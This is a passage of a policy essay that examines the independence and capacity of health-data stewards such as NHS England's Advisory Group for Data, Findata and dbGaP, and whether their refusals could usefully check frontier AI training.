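Until 2023 a separate public body, NHS Digital, controlled access to much of England's national health data. The Independent Group Advising on the Release of Data (IGARD) reviewed requests for that data. According to UKAuthority's *IGARD takes over from DAAG with a brief to improve accountability*, IGARD replaced an older group that advised on only two kinds of data. IGARD's *Minutes of meeting held via videoconference 26 January 2023* (2023) list nine members, and list NHS Digital's staff separately.

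Six days after that meeting, NHS England absorbed NHS Digital. Nicola Byrne, the National Data Guardian, advises on the use of health and care data. She saw the case for greater efficiency but also an "inherent tension" in having one organisation both look after the data and seek to use it (HSJ's *NHSE must ‘demonstrate it is trustworthy’ on data says watchdog*). Kingsley Manning, a former chair of NHS Digital, called the merger a "significant retrograde step" (pharmaphorum's *Ex-NHS Digital head says merger into NHS England is a mistake*).

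The government tried to reassure critics with statutory guidance, the Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS England’s protection of patient data* (2023). HTN's *Government publishes draft guidance on NHS protection of patient data* (2023) reported that a draft had asked for a data advisory group that would "include independent advisers". That wording allowed NHS England's own staff to be members too. NHS England then created the Advisory Group for Data, which built on IGARD's work, according to its *Who the Advisory Group for Data (AGD) are and what they do*.

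At first, NHS England's staff had a limited role. In October 2023, before the group had agreed terms of reference, NHS England proposed that its representatives attend meetings without being listed as members or formally joining any consensus. The later terms gave NHS England three seats, one each for its data protection office, its analytics team and the team of its Caldicott Guardian, who is responsible for protecting patients' confidentiality. The terms say most members at any meeting should be independent. A quorum is five, including at least three independent members and two from NHS England (NHS England).

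On 12 June 2025, when the group considered the eight Covid projects left over from the programme that included Foresight, it had no independent majority. NHS England recorded three independent members and three of its own. The group decided that it could proceed, and that one NHS England member would sit out any vote. This happened again that year:

| Meeting | Independent members | NHS England members |
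|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 3 | 3 |
| 26 June 2025, part of one item | 3 | 3 |
| 7 August 2025 | 3 | 3 |
| 23 October 2025, several items | 3 | 3 |
| 23 April 2026 | 4 | 3 |
| 11 June 2026, most items | 5 | 4, two of them delegates for the same seat |

In June 2025, members of the Advisory Group for Data suggested an annual count of meetings without an independent majority, and according to NHS England they were still suggesting it in October. Attendance was better at the 2026 meetings in the table, by which time three new independent members and a new chair, Jon Fistein, had joined. Fistein writes in *A new chapter for the Advisory Group for Data* that all four came through open public recruitment and that no independent member works for NHS England.

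The terms also require a representative of the Senior Information Risk Owner, the official whose decisions the group advises on, to attend. The representative missed the opening items on 12 June 2025, so the meeting lacked a quorum until it reached the eight projects. The chair and the representative had agreed that it could go ahead. In June 2026 the representative missed an entire meeting, again after agreeing that it could go ahead (Advisory Group for Data). The arrangement has worked so far, but an adviser shouldn't need the consent of the office it advises to hold a valid meeting.

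Having NHS England staff as members has not stopped the group from opposing requests. On 11 June 2026 it advised against three of the four requests it considered from universities and research institutes, according to NHS England. One was for an Oxford project that uses AI to study chest diseases. The group thought two companies, Optellum and GE Healthcare, appeared to be deciding how and why the data would be used. A year earlier, four members opposed the last of the eight Covid projects. Only three independent members were present, so at least one of the opponents must have worked for NHS England.

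The attendance records are still a useful warning sign. The balance of members would matter more if the group could veto training runs, because a single vote could then decide whether a run went ahead.

### The power to replace a steward

IGARD disappeared when the government merged the organisation it advised, NHS Digital, and not because of one unpopular refusal. Written evidence to UK Parliament before the merger had pointed out that NHS Digital was legally independent of the health department and other NHS bodies, and that a new bill would let the health secretary move its functions elsewhere.

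The replacement group soon came under pressure too. In July 2023, while its terms were still a draft, an NHS England committee concluded that the group should be audited to ensure that its decisions "are proportionate and are not unnecessarily disruptive to delivery and transformation". A member of the Lords asked whether this was consistent with a minister's earlier promise that the merger would not weaken data protection (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*). The government replied that the group was central to keeping that promise.

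The following January, the group complained that its draft terms had gone to the committee without anyone telling it, according to a later question on Parallel Parliament. It also thought the committee might have misunderstood its advisory role. Auditing advisers is reasonable, but an audit that measures how much their advice disrupts the organisation they advise gives them a reason to object less often.

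The group may soon have a different parent body, because the government plans to move NHS England's data responsibilities to the health department. Fistein says the group will continue through the transition. In 2026 the health policy researcher Hugh Alderwick told MPs that appointments needed more independent checks under the new arrangements, and he also named data infrastructure as a concern (UK Parliament).

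An organisation can also keep its advisers but send them fewer cases. In April 2026 NHS England proposed to approve some requests to use OpenSAFELY, a secure system for analysing health records, without asking the group. Members broadly supported the idea, and NHS England agreed to test it first on six applications that the group would review. This looks like a sensible way to save time on routine cases. It would be more worrying if an organisation narrowed its steward's remit soon after an unwelcome decision, or rewrote the steward's terms without telling the steward.

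### What the National Data Guardian was not told

The office of the National Data Guardian (2026) is more secure than the Advisory Group for Data, because it exists by statute and NHS England can't abolish it. But it has no power to investigate, and in 2026 this proved a serious weakness.

NHS England's Federated Data Platform connects health information from across the NHS. One part of it, the National Data Integration Tenant, holds some records that identify patients, including data on cancer waiting times. NHS England's data protection impact assessment, which set out who could see the data and what the risks were, limited access to identifiable records to NHS staff. The National Data Guardian and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) both reviewed the assessment.

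Journalists then reported that outside contractors also had access, and the programme team confirmed it. The National Data Guardian had not known and asked for an explanation. NHS England admitted in its *Response to the National Data Guardian’s request for clarification* that the assessment was wrong, and apologised. Three engineers from the American company Palantir had administrative access. As of 15 June, another 33 engineers from various suppliers had more limited access for particular projects. NHS England said that the engineers did not routinely look at patient data and that its staff checked the access logs every month.

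The government told Parliament something different. Its answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* was that the assessments did account for limited administrative access by authorised personnel, including suppliers. This is hard to reconcile with NHS England's apology.

The title of Stan (2026), *NHS England admits it hid Palantir's access to patient data*, overstates what NHS England admitted. It admitted an error, not concealment, and said its website had always mentioned that suppliers could have access. But an honest omission affects a reviewer in much the same way as a deliberate one. Two official bodies read the assessment, and neither could tell it was wrong.

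NHS England said that the contractors' access was technically necessary, but the National Data Guardian replied in July that it could not verify this independently. It therefore still had to rely on NHS England's explanation.

One sign of this route to capture is that reviewers learn important facts from the press. Signs also appear in their minutes. On 12 June 2025 the Advisory Group for Data noted that it had received a "curated set of documentation" on the Covid projects. In 2026 another advisory group had its draft minutes revised because they did not properly reflect its concern about the error in the assessment (NHS England's *Data Transformation Check and Challenge Group*).

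A frontier developer would control even more of what its steward knew, and might have a stronger reason to leave something out.

### Stewards that companies create

Companies have sometimes set up their own overseers. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI company, appointed a panel of public figures to review its health work, which included an app that used patient records from London's Royal Free hospital. The panel could commission its own audits and criticise the company in public. It published reports in 2017 and 2018, and the second raised concerns about the company's business model and potential monopoly power.

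DeepMind's health review panel had information and freedom to speak, but no veto and no protection from DeepMind itself. It ended after Google announced in November 2018 that it would take over DeepMind's health team. An outside regulator, the UK Information Commissioner's Office, made the most important finding about the project. It ruled in 2017 that the Royal Free had broken data protection law when it gave DeepMind 1.6 million patients' records, under a deal that predated the panel.

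Sidewalk Labs, another company in Google's corporate group, planned a steward with more power. It wanted to build a district full of sensors on Toronto's waterfront, and in 2018 it proposed a civic data trust to decide who could collect and use the data. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner for Ontario, resigned as an adviser that October because the company would not guarantee that everyone collecting data would remove identifying details at the source. The company dropped the trust in 2019 after negotiations with the public agency in charge of the waterfront, and abandoned the project in 2020. The trust never reviewed a request, so the case doesn't show whether such a body would have stood up to its founder.

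Cosmos is a collection of de-identified records from 310 health systems that use software from the American company Epic. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, have already used it to train Comet, a family of models that predict medical events in much the same way as Foresight. They trained Comet on the records of 118 million patients, about twice as many as were used for Foresight, and its largest model had 1 billion parameters, about four times as many as Foresight.

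A council elected by the participating health systems governs Cosmos, and only systems that contribute data can use it or the tools built from it. The election gives hospitals a say they would lack if Epic chose the council, but the patients whose records trained the models do not elect it. The council is not independent by the definition used here, because those who elect it are largely the same hospitals that benefit when it approves new tools.

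Most of Comet's developers worked for Epic, and one of their co-authors, Daniella Meeker, listed affiliations with both Yale and the Cosmos council. This doesn't show that Meeker took part in any decision about the project. A council needs members who understand the data, but when one of them is also involved in a project, it should publish whether that member stepped aside. The Cosmos council has the power to decide, but it consists of insiders. A checkpoint on frontier training would need outsiders with that power, which DeepMind's outside reviewers did not have.

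### Evidence for the usual safeguards

The best evidence on funding comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

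The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the fixed fee achieved alone. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging a model. But the experiment tested a conflict very similar to the one at commercial ethics boards, and its results support fixed funding and outside appointment. A data steward could draw its budget from a levy on all large developers, and an outside body could set the amount and choose the steward's members. Open recruitment, which the Advisory Group for Data uses, is a weaker protection if the organisation that wants the data still makes the final choice.

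Fixed terms stop a government or company from dismissing a member after an unwelcome vote. The evidence for them is indirect and comes from central banks. In 1992 Alex Cukierman and colleagues found that developing countries that replaced their central bank governors more often tended to have higher inflation. High inflation may also lead governments to dismiss governors, so it is unclear which causes which. Non-renewable terms of five or six years would at least remove the temptation to please whoever decides on reappointment. They would not have saved IGARD, because the body itself needed protection as well as its members.

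Publishing dissent takes little effort and helps outsiders more than it restrains decision-makers. The minutes of 12 June 2025 gave the number of members on each side but not their names, yet readers could still work out that at least one NHS England member had opposed a project. If minutes included names, readers could also see whether the NHS England members usually voted together. There is no good evidence that publication changes decisions, and members may speak less frankly if they expect to be quoted. A steward could publish votes and reasons without a transcript.

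A right to inspect has stronger support. The National Data Guardian would have had a better chance of discovering the contractors' access if its staff could have examined the system's access list. American experience also suggests that the depth of an inspection matters. According to GAO, the health department's research protection office sends 8 to 10 people, reads the documents of 30 to 50 studies and watches the board meet. It carried out only 29 routine inspections from 2010 to 2021, but 52% of them found that a board had broken the rules. The FDA did far more inspections, looked at no more than three studies in each, and found serious problems in 4%. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first includes minor breaches, but a short visit can miss a lot.

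An overseer could also copy GAO's undercover test by sending a steward an invented request with a hidden danger, such as one in which a company with no real laboratory asks for measurements of a virus. If the steward approved it, that would be a clear warning, although one failed test wouldn't show whether the steward had been captured or was careless.

Shabani and colleagues suggest allowing appeals to an independent steering committee, or to an ombudsman where there is no committee. The committee would also check whether the reviewers follow their guidelines. This could help an applicant whom a rival has unfairly refused, but nobody appears to have compared access decisions with and without it. An ordinary appeal can also correct only refusals, because a developer that gets its data has no reason to complain. To correct undue approvals, a steward would have to let outvoted members, or representatives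 of the people in the data, appeal too, and hold back the data until someone had heard the appeal.

### Using what insiders know

Strict independence has a drawback, because the people with a stake in the data often understand it best. Shabani and colleagues acknowledge that the scientists who collected the data may remember what worried the participants, and that participants may trust those scientists more than a distant committee. An outsider could easily have missed the error that NHS England corrected at the meeting of 11 June 2026. Another body's public register had given the size of a childhood arthritis study as 500 patients instead of about 3,500.

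This objection is stronger for a frontier model. Few people outside the leading companies have trained one, and a committee that excluded everyone with industry experience might not know which questions to ask. It could refuse harmless requests out of caution or approve dangerous ones because the applicants sounded competent.

But insiders can share their knowledge without having a vote. The Advisory Group for Data worked roughly this way in October 2023, when NHS England's representatives attended but did not formally join any consensus. A steward for AI training could question the developer's engineers, then ask them to leave while it decides. It could also hire people who used to work for developers, if they have sold their shares and agree not to return to the industry for a few years. The steward would have to pay them well, because they would be giving up some of the highest salaries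 in the world.

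## Making review work at the size of frontier training

A committee can spend an afternoon questioning one developer's engineers, but a developer that needs permission for hundreds of datasets from stewards in several countries would require many more of these sessions. Most stewards already have a queue of requests.

### How much existing bodies get through

dbGaP, the American archive of genetic and health data, is the busiest large health-data body with recent official figures. NIH, which runs it, counted an average of 4,430 access requests a year from 1,123 investigators (NIH, 2026). Running the system takes 25 staff and $7.5 million a year. NIH's breakdown of the cost lists software developers, managers and content specialists but not the federal employees who sit on the access committees, so we can't tell from it how many people it takes to judge the requests.

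Findata, the Finnish permit authority, handles far fewer. Its median time to a decision was 82 days and its fastest decision took 10, according to *Quantify leads with most Findata permits issued in 2024* (2025). In it, Quantify Research, a company that applies for these permits, summarizes Findata's annual review.

Two Finnish bodies outside health are useful comparisons. Statistics Finland licenses researchers to use official records and counts applications for new projects separately from changes to existing ones (*Granted user licences*). The Finnish Social Science Data Archive, which holds surveys and interviews, handles many more requests than Statistics Finland, according to its *Downloads of archived datasets remained stable*.

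| Body | Requests in a year | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| dbGaP | 4,430 (two-year average) | Access lasts a year, then needs renewal |
| Findata | 316 (2024) | 114 new permits, 183 amended permits |
| Statistics Finland | 108 new, 349 changes (2025) | 82 new licences, 346 changed licences |
| Finnish Social Science Data Archive | 6,320 (2025) | 7,279 datasets delivered |

UK Biobank's total of more than 4,000 projects between 2012 and 2024 averages roughly 330 a year. The best comparison for NHS England is an old one from its predecessor, which made 3,059 releases between 2005 and 2013, or fewer than 400 a year.

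Slow review delays research. *European health regulations reduce registry-based research* cites a survey of 430 doctors in Finland in 2021, two years after the law that created Findata. In the survey, 79% said getting a permit had become more complex and 55% said projects had been delayed. Doctors with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, but an 82-day median three years later suggests that their complaints had some basis.

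The number of requests a frontier developer would add depends on what counts as a source, and developers don't publish a list. The Pile, a public training collection from 2020, combined 22 datasets. C4, a cleaned-up web scrape that Google released in 2019, contained pages from about 15 million websites, by the *Washington Post*'s count. Anthropic's public summary describes broad categories, such as licensed material and private datasets, without saying how many datasets each contains. No committee could review 15 million websites, so a checkpoint has to concentrate on datasets that already have a steward or that a law puts on a list.

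Pretraining takes weeks or months, and Findata's median wait is nearly three months. A developer can apply early for pretraining data. The wait is more of a problem in post-training, when the developer may discover a weakness in the model and want specialist records to fix it before the planned release.

### Seven reviewers for a thousand datasets

Suppose a developer asks for 1,000 datasets, and three people each spend four hours reviewing every one. That takes 12,000 hours, or about seven full-time reviewers working 1,700 hours a year. At the average pay and benefits of dbGaP's staff, about $215,000 each, they would cost $1.5 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

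The total depends heavily on the assumptions. If ten developers each made 1,000 requests four times a year and nobody reused earlier work, the stewards would need about 280 reviewers. In practice, many requests would concern the same datasets, and reviewing a dataset again should be quicker. But a difficult request could take much longer than four hours, especially if the steward wants outside testers to train small models with and without the data.

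Reviewing each dataset separately also misses the risk EBRC warned about, that harmless records can become dangerous when combined. A thousand datasets make 499,500 possible pairs. One person who spent ten minutes on each pair would need about 49 years, and some dangerous combinations might involve more than two datasets. Somebody would have to look at the developer's whole data mixture and decide which combinations deserve attention, and a steward that sees only the application it received can't do that.

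More funding for reviewers would not fix every delay. Lawson and colleagues quote NIH officials as saying that dbGaP's process could not be sped up simply by "throwing more people at the crank". A new reviewer can't supply a missing document or make a university confirm a researcher's identity.

### Twenty stewards and one refusal

A developer that needs permission from several stewards can face a high chance of refusal even if each steward rarely refuses. If 20 stewards each refuse 5% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

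That refusal blocks the run if the law requires every steward to agree before training starts, or if the project needs the refused dataset, as a study linking cancer registrations to deaths needs both sets of records. Otherwise the developer leaves the dataset out and trains on the other 19. On average it would lose one source in 20, which would matter little if the sources were interchangeable. It would have no data only if all 20 stewards refused, which would practically never happen at these odds.

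The 64% chance of at least one refusal assumes that the stewards decide independently. If all 20 followed the same guidance and always agreed, that chance would fall to 5%, but any refusal would leave the developer with none of the data. Coordinated stewards would therefore obstruct ordinary requests less often but be much harder to avoid when they do refuse.

Delays add up in a similar way. If each of the 20 stewards had an even chance of deciding within 82 days, the chance that all 20 would do so would be about one in a million. A rule that requires every approval makes the developer wait for the slowest steward, even if nobody objects.

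Refusals by individual data stewards are a poor way to stop dangerous training. Requiring every steward to approve a run would delay most runs for reasons unrelated to danger, but without that requirement a single refusal usually changes very little. This is another reason to reserve binding refusals for the few datasets that matter and to make the rest of the process faster.

### Limits that software can read

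Translating each dataset's permitted uses into standard codes can save time. The Data Use Ontology, which the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health approved as a standard in 2019, is a vocabulary of such codes. By November 2021, repositories on several continents were using it, according to *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets*.

The codes form a hierarchy. "Health, medical or biomedical research" sits below "general research use", so a dataset open to general research can also be used for a medical study. A dataset restricted to diabetes research could not be used to study asthma. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* describes how DUOS, software from the Broad Institute in the United States, compares the dataset's code with the request's code, with the aim of reaching the same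 decision a committee would.

*A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators* (Rahimzadeh, Baek and colleagues, 2024) reports that DUOS agreed with human decisions 100% of the time in tests, and that the codes could describe 93% of the genomic datasets in dbGaP. Jonathan Lawson, who co-wrote both the interview study and the test of DUOS, works at the Broad Institute.

If a test contained 100 requests, for example, a perfect score would still be compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 3%. The mix of requests matters more than the number. The cancer genome office approved every project in its first two years, so a program that approved everything would have agreed with it perfectly. A convincing test would include many requests that a careful committee should refuse. Agreement with a committee is also a modest standard, because Trace and Kolstoe found that committees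 reviewing the same study often raise different concerns.

Applicants choose the codes for their own requests, so the software checks only what they declare. A developer could describe a general-purpose model as medical research, and the software would report a match. To prevent this, a person would have to compare the code with the actual training plan, which would use up some of the time the software saves.

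The codes also describe what participants consented to, but hazardous measurements of a virus may involve no participants. A steward could add its own codes, such as "no training of generative models" or "only inside our secure environment", but could not easily write one for "dangerous when combined with the developer's other data".

### What committee members think of automation

Between April and August 2022, Rahimzadeh and colleagues interviewed 17 members of data access committees in 13 sessions. The committees were in seven countries, and most reviewed requests by hand. Their application forms ran from 3 to 18 pages.

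The members liked the idea of software that would check whether a form was complete, confirm the applicant's identity and compare the request with the original consent. One member's committee had nine people, all directors or professors, and sometimes waited a long time for everyone to read an application. That member thought the rest of the committee would accept automation if it did half the work. Another committee was considering taking applications only in certain months if demand grew.

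All the interviewees rejected full automation. They doubted that software could judge a sensitive study, where a community's history or the circumstances in which people gave their data might matter. One pointed out that the committee had community members partly for this reason. In the earlier survey, 29% of respondents were interested in automatic decisions for datasets open to general research, but only 11% for research on ancestry.

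Lack of money and institutional attention were practical obstacles. Research grants often pay for collecting data but not for managing access to it afterwards. One member thought the institution would act only after "something bad happening", which is discouraging for a checkpoint meant to act beforehand.

The seventeen people interviewed can't represent every committee. Many worked at large, well-funded institutions, and many knew of the access standards that the interviewers had helped write, which may have made them more polite about automation. But the division of labour they describe is sensible for AI requests too. Software can check for problems such as missing signatures, which gives the committee more time to ask what the model is for.

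### Standing approval for trusted users

Stewards repeat a lot of checks on people they already know. At Statistics Finland, changes to existing licences outnumbered new applications by more than three to one in 2025. In May 2026, the *Application processing queue* showed a delay of about four weeks before staff started on even a minor change, such as adding a user.

A standing approval would avoid some of this. *Simplifying research access to genomics and health data with Library Cards* proposes a reusable credential that confirms who a researcher is, so a steward would only have to check whether the project suits the data. All of Us, a large American health study, signs its agreement with the researcher's institution. Most of the NIH platforms described in *Cloud-based biomedical data storage and analysis for genomic research* instead send individual requests through dbGaP. NIH's new application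 system lets investigators renew an unchanged project with a shorter form and add outside collaborators to one application, so that each collaborator no longer has to submit a copy.

Academic users' past behaviour gives some reason to trust them. By July 2018, NIH had approved 42,292 requests and identified 38 violations, or about one in 1,100, according to NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. Some were software errors or mistakes by the people who submitted the data. But the rules rely on users to report their own violations within 24 hours, so the count probably misses violations that someone wanted to hide.

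Under standing approval, reviewers don't take a fresh look at each project. With Foresight, they had approved a programme of Covid studies, and nobody went back to ask them about a generative model. Approved accounts can also be misused. Two of the people responsible for the UK Biobank listings had used a registered researcher's account.

A standing approval could cover what changes slowly at a frontier developer, such as its ownership, legal agreements and computer security. Each training run would still need a separate decision on its purpose, data mixture and planned release. A new model should not count as a minor amendment, even if its name is similar to the previous model's.

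### When one steward accepts another's decision

Mutual recognition would let stewards accept one another's approvals. A European pilot on infectious diseases and medicines showed how much duplication this might remove. *The European Health Data Space in communicable diseases surveillance* reports that approval and access in one of the pilot's studies took between one and twelve months, depending on the data holder. Applications had to be in the local language. France sent the project to two committees, one after the other, while Croatia used one board and finished in under six months. The Finnish team already had the data from earlier Covid work but needed new permission to reuse it.

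Some of these differences are deliberate. *User journeys in cross-European secondary use of health data* found that Norway tried to limit the detail in each record, while France focused on reducing the number of people in the sample. If France had to accept a Norwegian approval as it stood, French patients could lose the protection their own reviewers considered most important.

The larger danger is that an applicant will choose the most lenient steward, as it could among the five hospital groups that held similar records. If approval from any one of 20 stewards were valid everywhere, an applicant that took a dangerous request to all 20 would have an 88% chance of approval (1 − 0.9²⁰), even if each steward independently refused such requests 90% of the time.

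Stewards could avoid this by recognising only parts of each other's work. Sharing the results of a company's identity check or data centre inspection would save time without settling whether the project is safe. For hazardous data, they could recognise refusals as well as approvals, so that an applicant would have to resolve the first steward's objection before trying the next. A mistaken refusal would then apply in every country, so applicants would need a quick way to appeal.

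### Full review for the riskiest data

The Finnish social science archive can handle 20 times as many applications as Findata partly because most of its datasets are less sensitive and many of its users are students who want data for coursework. An AI steward could similarly put most of its effort into a small part of its collection. The following split of the 1,000 datasets is invented.

| Risk | Datasets | Review | Total hours |
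|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | One person checks the software's decision for 10 minutes | 150 |
| Uncertain | 90 | One person spends 4 hours | 360 |
| High | 10 | Three people spend 100 hours each | 3,000 |

The total is 3,510 hours, which is work for about two full-time reviewers instead of seven. Each high-risk dataset gets 25 times as much attention as under the equal split.

This arrangement depends on correct sorting. If the steward wrongly puts one of the ten hazardous datasets in the low-risk group, it gets only ten minutes of review. Random checks would probably miss it, since reviewing 45 of the 900 in full would have a 5% chance of including it. A simple rule would be safer, such as sending all new measurements of how listed viruses spread straight to full review. The five Biosecurity Data Levels proposed in 2026 could provide the categories.

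Sorting also gives applicants a reason to split a dangerous request into several that each look routine. The steward would have to track the total each developer had received over time and review it when it crossed a limit. Software has an advantage in this task over a new committee member, who wouldn't have seen the earlier requests.

### Training without moving the data

Federated training is meant to remove the need to hand over data. A coordinator sends a copy of the model to each hospital. The hospital trains it on its own records, which never leave the hospital, and sends back the changed weights. The coordinator averages the weights from all the hospitals, usually counting those from hospitals with more data more heavily, and sends the result out for another round.

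Burkhart, Solo and colleagues tested this in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026), using 122,251 intensive-care stays from two Chicago institutions, the University of Chicago and Northwestern Medicine, and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Specialists had first translated the three sets of records into a common format. The model had 76.9 million parameters and learned to predict the next event in a patient's stay, much as Foresight did.

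The researchers gave the model the first 24 hours of each stay and used the result to predict 12 later outcomes, including death and the need for a ventilator. They used the same kind of score as Hayes and colleagues did for membership inference attacks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the averages after one pass through the training data, with ten rounds of averaging for the federated model:

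| Tested on patients from | Trained on that system's own data | Federated across all three | Trained on pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Chicago | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.790 |
| Northwestern | 0.794 | 0.790 | 0.802 |
| Beth Israel Deaconess | 0.798 | 0.784 | 0.808 |

Federated training kept most of the performance of pooled training, scoring within 0.011 to 0.024 of it. It also needed little communication. Splitting the training into five rounds instead of one raised the average score from 0.767 to 0.779, and going from ten rounds to 50 brought no further gain. The choice of method mattered, because a more elaborate way of combining the weights scored at least 0.13 below pooled training at every site.

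However, the federated model was no better than the one each hospital system could train alone. Joining helped mostly when a hospital had few records. Once a hospital had about 3,000 examples of its own, the model it trained alone was competitive.

In the study, models trained at one system and tested at another scored 0.768 on average, only 0.019 below the average for models tested where they were trained. A developer that two of the three systems had refused could have trained on the third and lost little performance, so refusing would have given those two systems little leverage. The study covered common problems in intensive care, and the result might differ for a rare disease.

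The researchers could compare the methods only because the hospitals had let them pool all the data. They tested whether the mathematics works, but not whether separate institutions can run such a project while keeping control of their data. Approved researchers can also get the Boston records under a data use agreement, so a developer with that approval wouldn't need the federation.

A frontier model would be much harder to train this way. Hospitals don't have tens of thousands of specialised chips, and a developer would have to send them its unreleased weights. It would be more practical to pretrain the model centrally and use the hospitals only for a short stage of post-training, perhaps adjusting a small set of added weights.

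### Whether keeping the data keeps the veto

A hospital in a federation can stop taking part at any time. This is an advantage over sending a copy of its records, because a developer that wants a second run must ask again. But the coordinator can keep any weights the hospital has already returned, and those weights contain information learned from the records.

Suppose a hospital leaves after five of ten rounds, having trained on a different tenth of its records in each. The current model has learned from half of the hospital's records. To remove their influence reliably, the coordinator would have to go back to the copy of the model saved before the hospital joined and repeat the later rounds without that hospital. Subtracting the hospital's contribution wouldn't be enough, because after the first round the other hospitals were training a model that already included it.

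The shared weights can leak records in the same ways as those of any other trained model. Casaletto, Bernier and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing*, warn that a dishonest member of the federation could also tamper with its updates to spoil the model or make it easier to attack. Encryption can hide each hospital's update from the coordinator, but it also makes tampering harder to spot and one hospital's contribution harder to remove later.

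Casaletto and colleagues explain that under European law, organisations that jointly decide how to use personal data can each be liable for all the resulting damage, unless they prove that they were not responsible in any way. A small hospital might reasonably refuse to join a federation with a large developer on those terms.

To keep a veto over the finished model, the hospitals would need to control the model as well as their data. They could run the coordinator themselves, so that the developer received no weights until the last check. They could also split the model's cryptographic key among themselves, so that nobody could use the model unless enough of them agreed. A frontier developer would be reluctant to give up that control in exchange for data from a few thousand hospital stays.

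### One permissive steward

Stewards in different places may compete without meaning to. Rahimzadeh and colleagues argue that investing in better systems is worthwhile because archives with efficient access procedures are likely to attract more users. That is a good reason for medical research, but if an archive's funding depends on how many people use it, competition for users could reward the archive that reviews requests least strictly.

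Under a recent Finnish reform, described in Eduskunta's *Betänkande ShUB 15/2025 rd* (2025), a parliamentary committee report, someone who wants data from several public bodies can still apply to Findata for all of it, or can apply to each body separately. If they apply separately, each body decides only on its own data. Dittmar & Indrenius' *The reform of the Finnish Act on the Secondary Use*, a law firm's summary, says the reform responds to complaints that the old law was unclear and difficult to apply.

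The choice doesn't let an applicant overrule a refusal, because only the refusing body can release its data, but it does make the combined data harder to judge. Experts told the parliamentary committee that it can be difficult to assess what happens when data from different holders are brought together, and the committee responded that the bodies would have to cooperate. A central authority could more easily notice when five modest requests add up to a worrying dataset.

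The reform also allows Findata to send records to a secure environment abroad, for example at a foreign university, if its protections are good enough. The records must first be anonymised or have names replaced with codes. Some experts objected that the law sets exact security requirements for Finnish systems but not for these foreign ones. The arrangement will last only until the European rules take over, but until then, conditions set in Finland may depend on someone in another country to enforce them.

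When stewards in different countries disagree, the effect of a refusal depends on whether their datasets can replace one another. If each country holds different patients' records, one permissive country can release only its own share. But if ten laboratories have measured the same property of the same virus, one permissive steward can supply everything the developer needs, and the other nine refusals have no effect. Hazardous biological data, where a veto would be most valuable, is often replaceable in this way.

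Data stewards could borrow a rule from export controls. The Australia Group is an informal arrangement among more than 40 countries that restrict trade in materials and equipment that could be used to make chemical or biological weapons. When one member refuses an export because of this risk, it tells the others, and they agree not to approve essentially the same sale without consulting it first. If stewards adopted this rule for a short list of datasets, one steward could still approve a request that another had refused, but only after hearing the reasons for the refusal.

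The rule has gaps because China and Russia are not members of the Australia Group, and a version for data would probably have similar gaps. Data would also be harder to control than laboratory equipment, because equipment has to be shipped across a border and a dataset only has to be downloaded once. An agreement among most of the laboratories making these measurements would still leave a refused developer fewer places to try again, as long as the laboratories reached it before any of them published the data.
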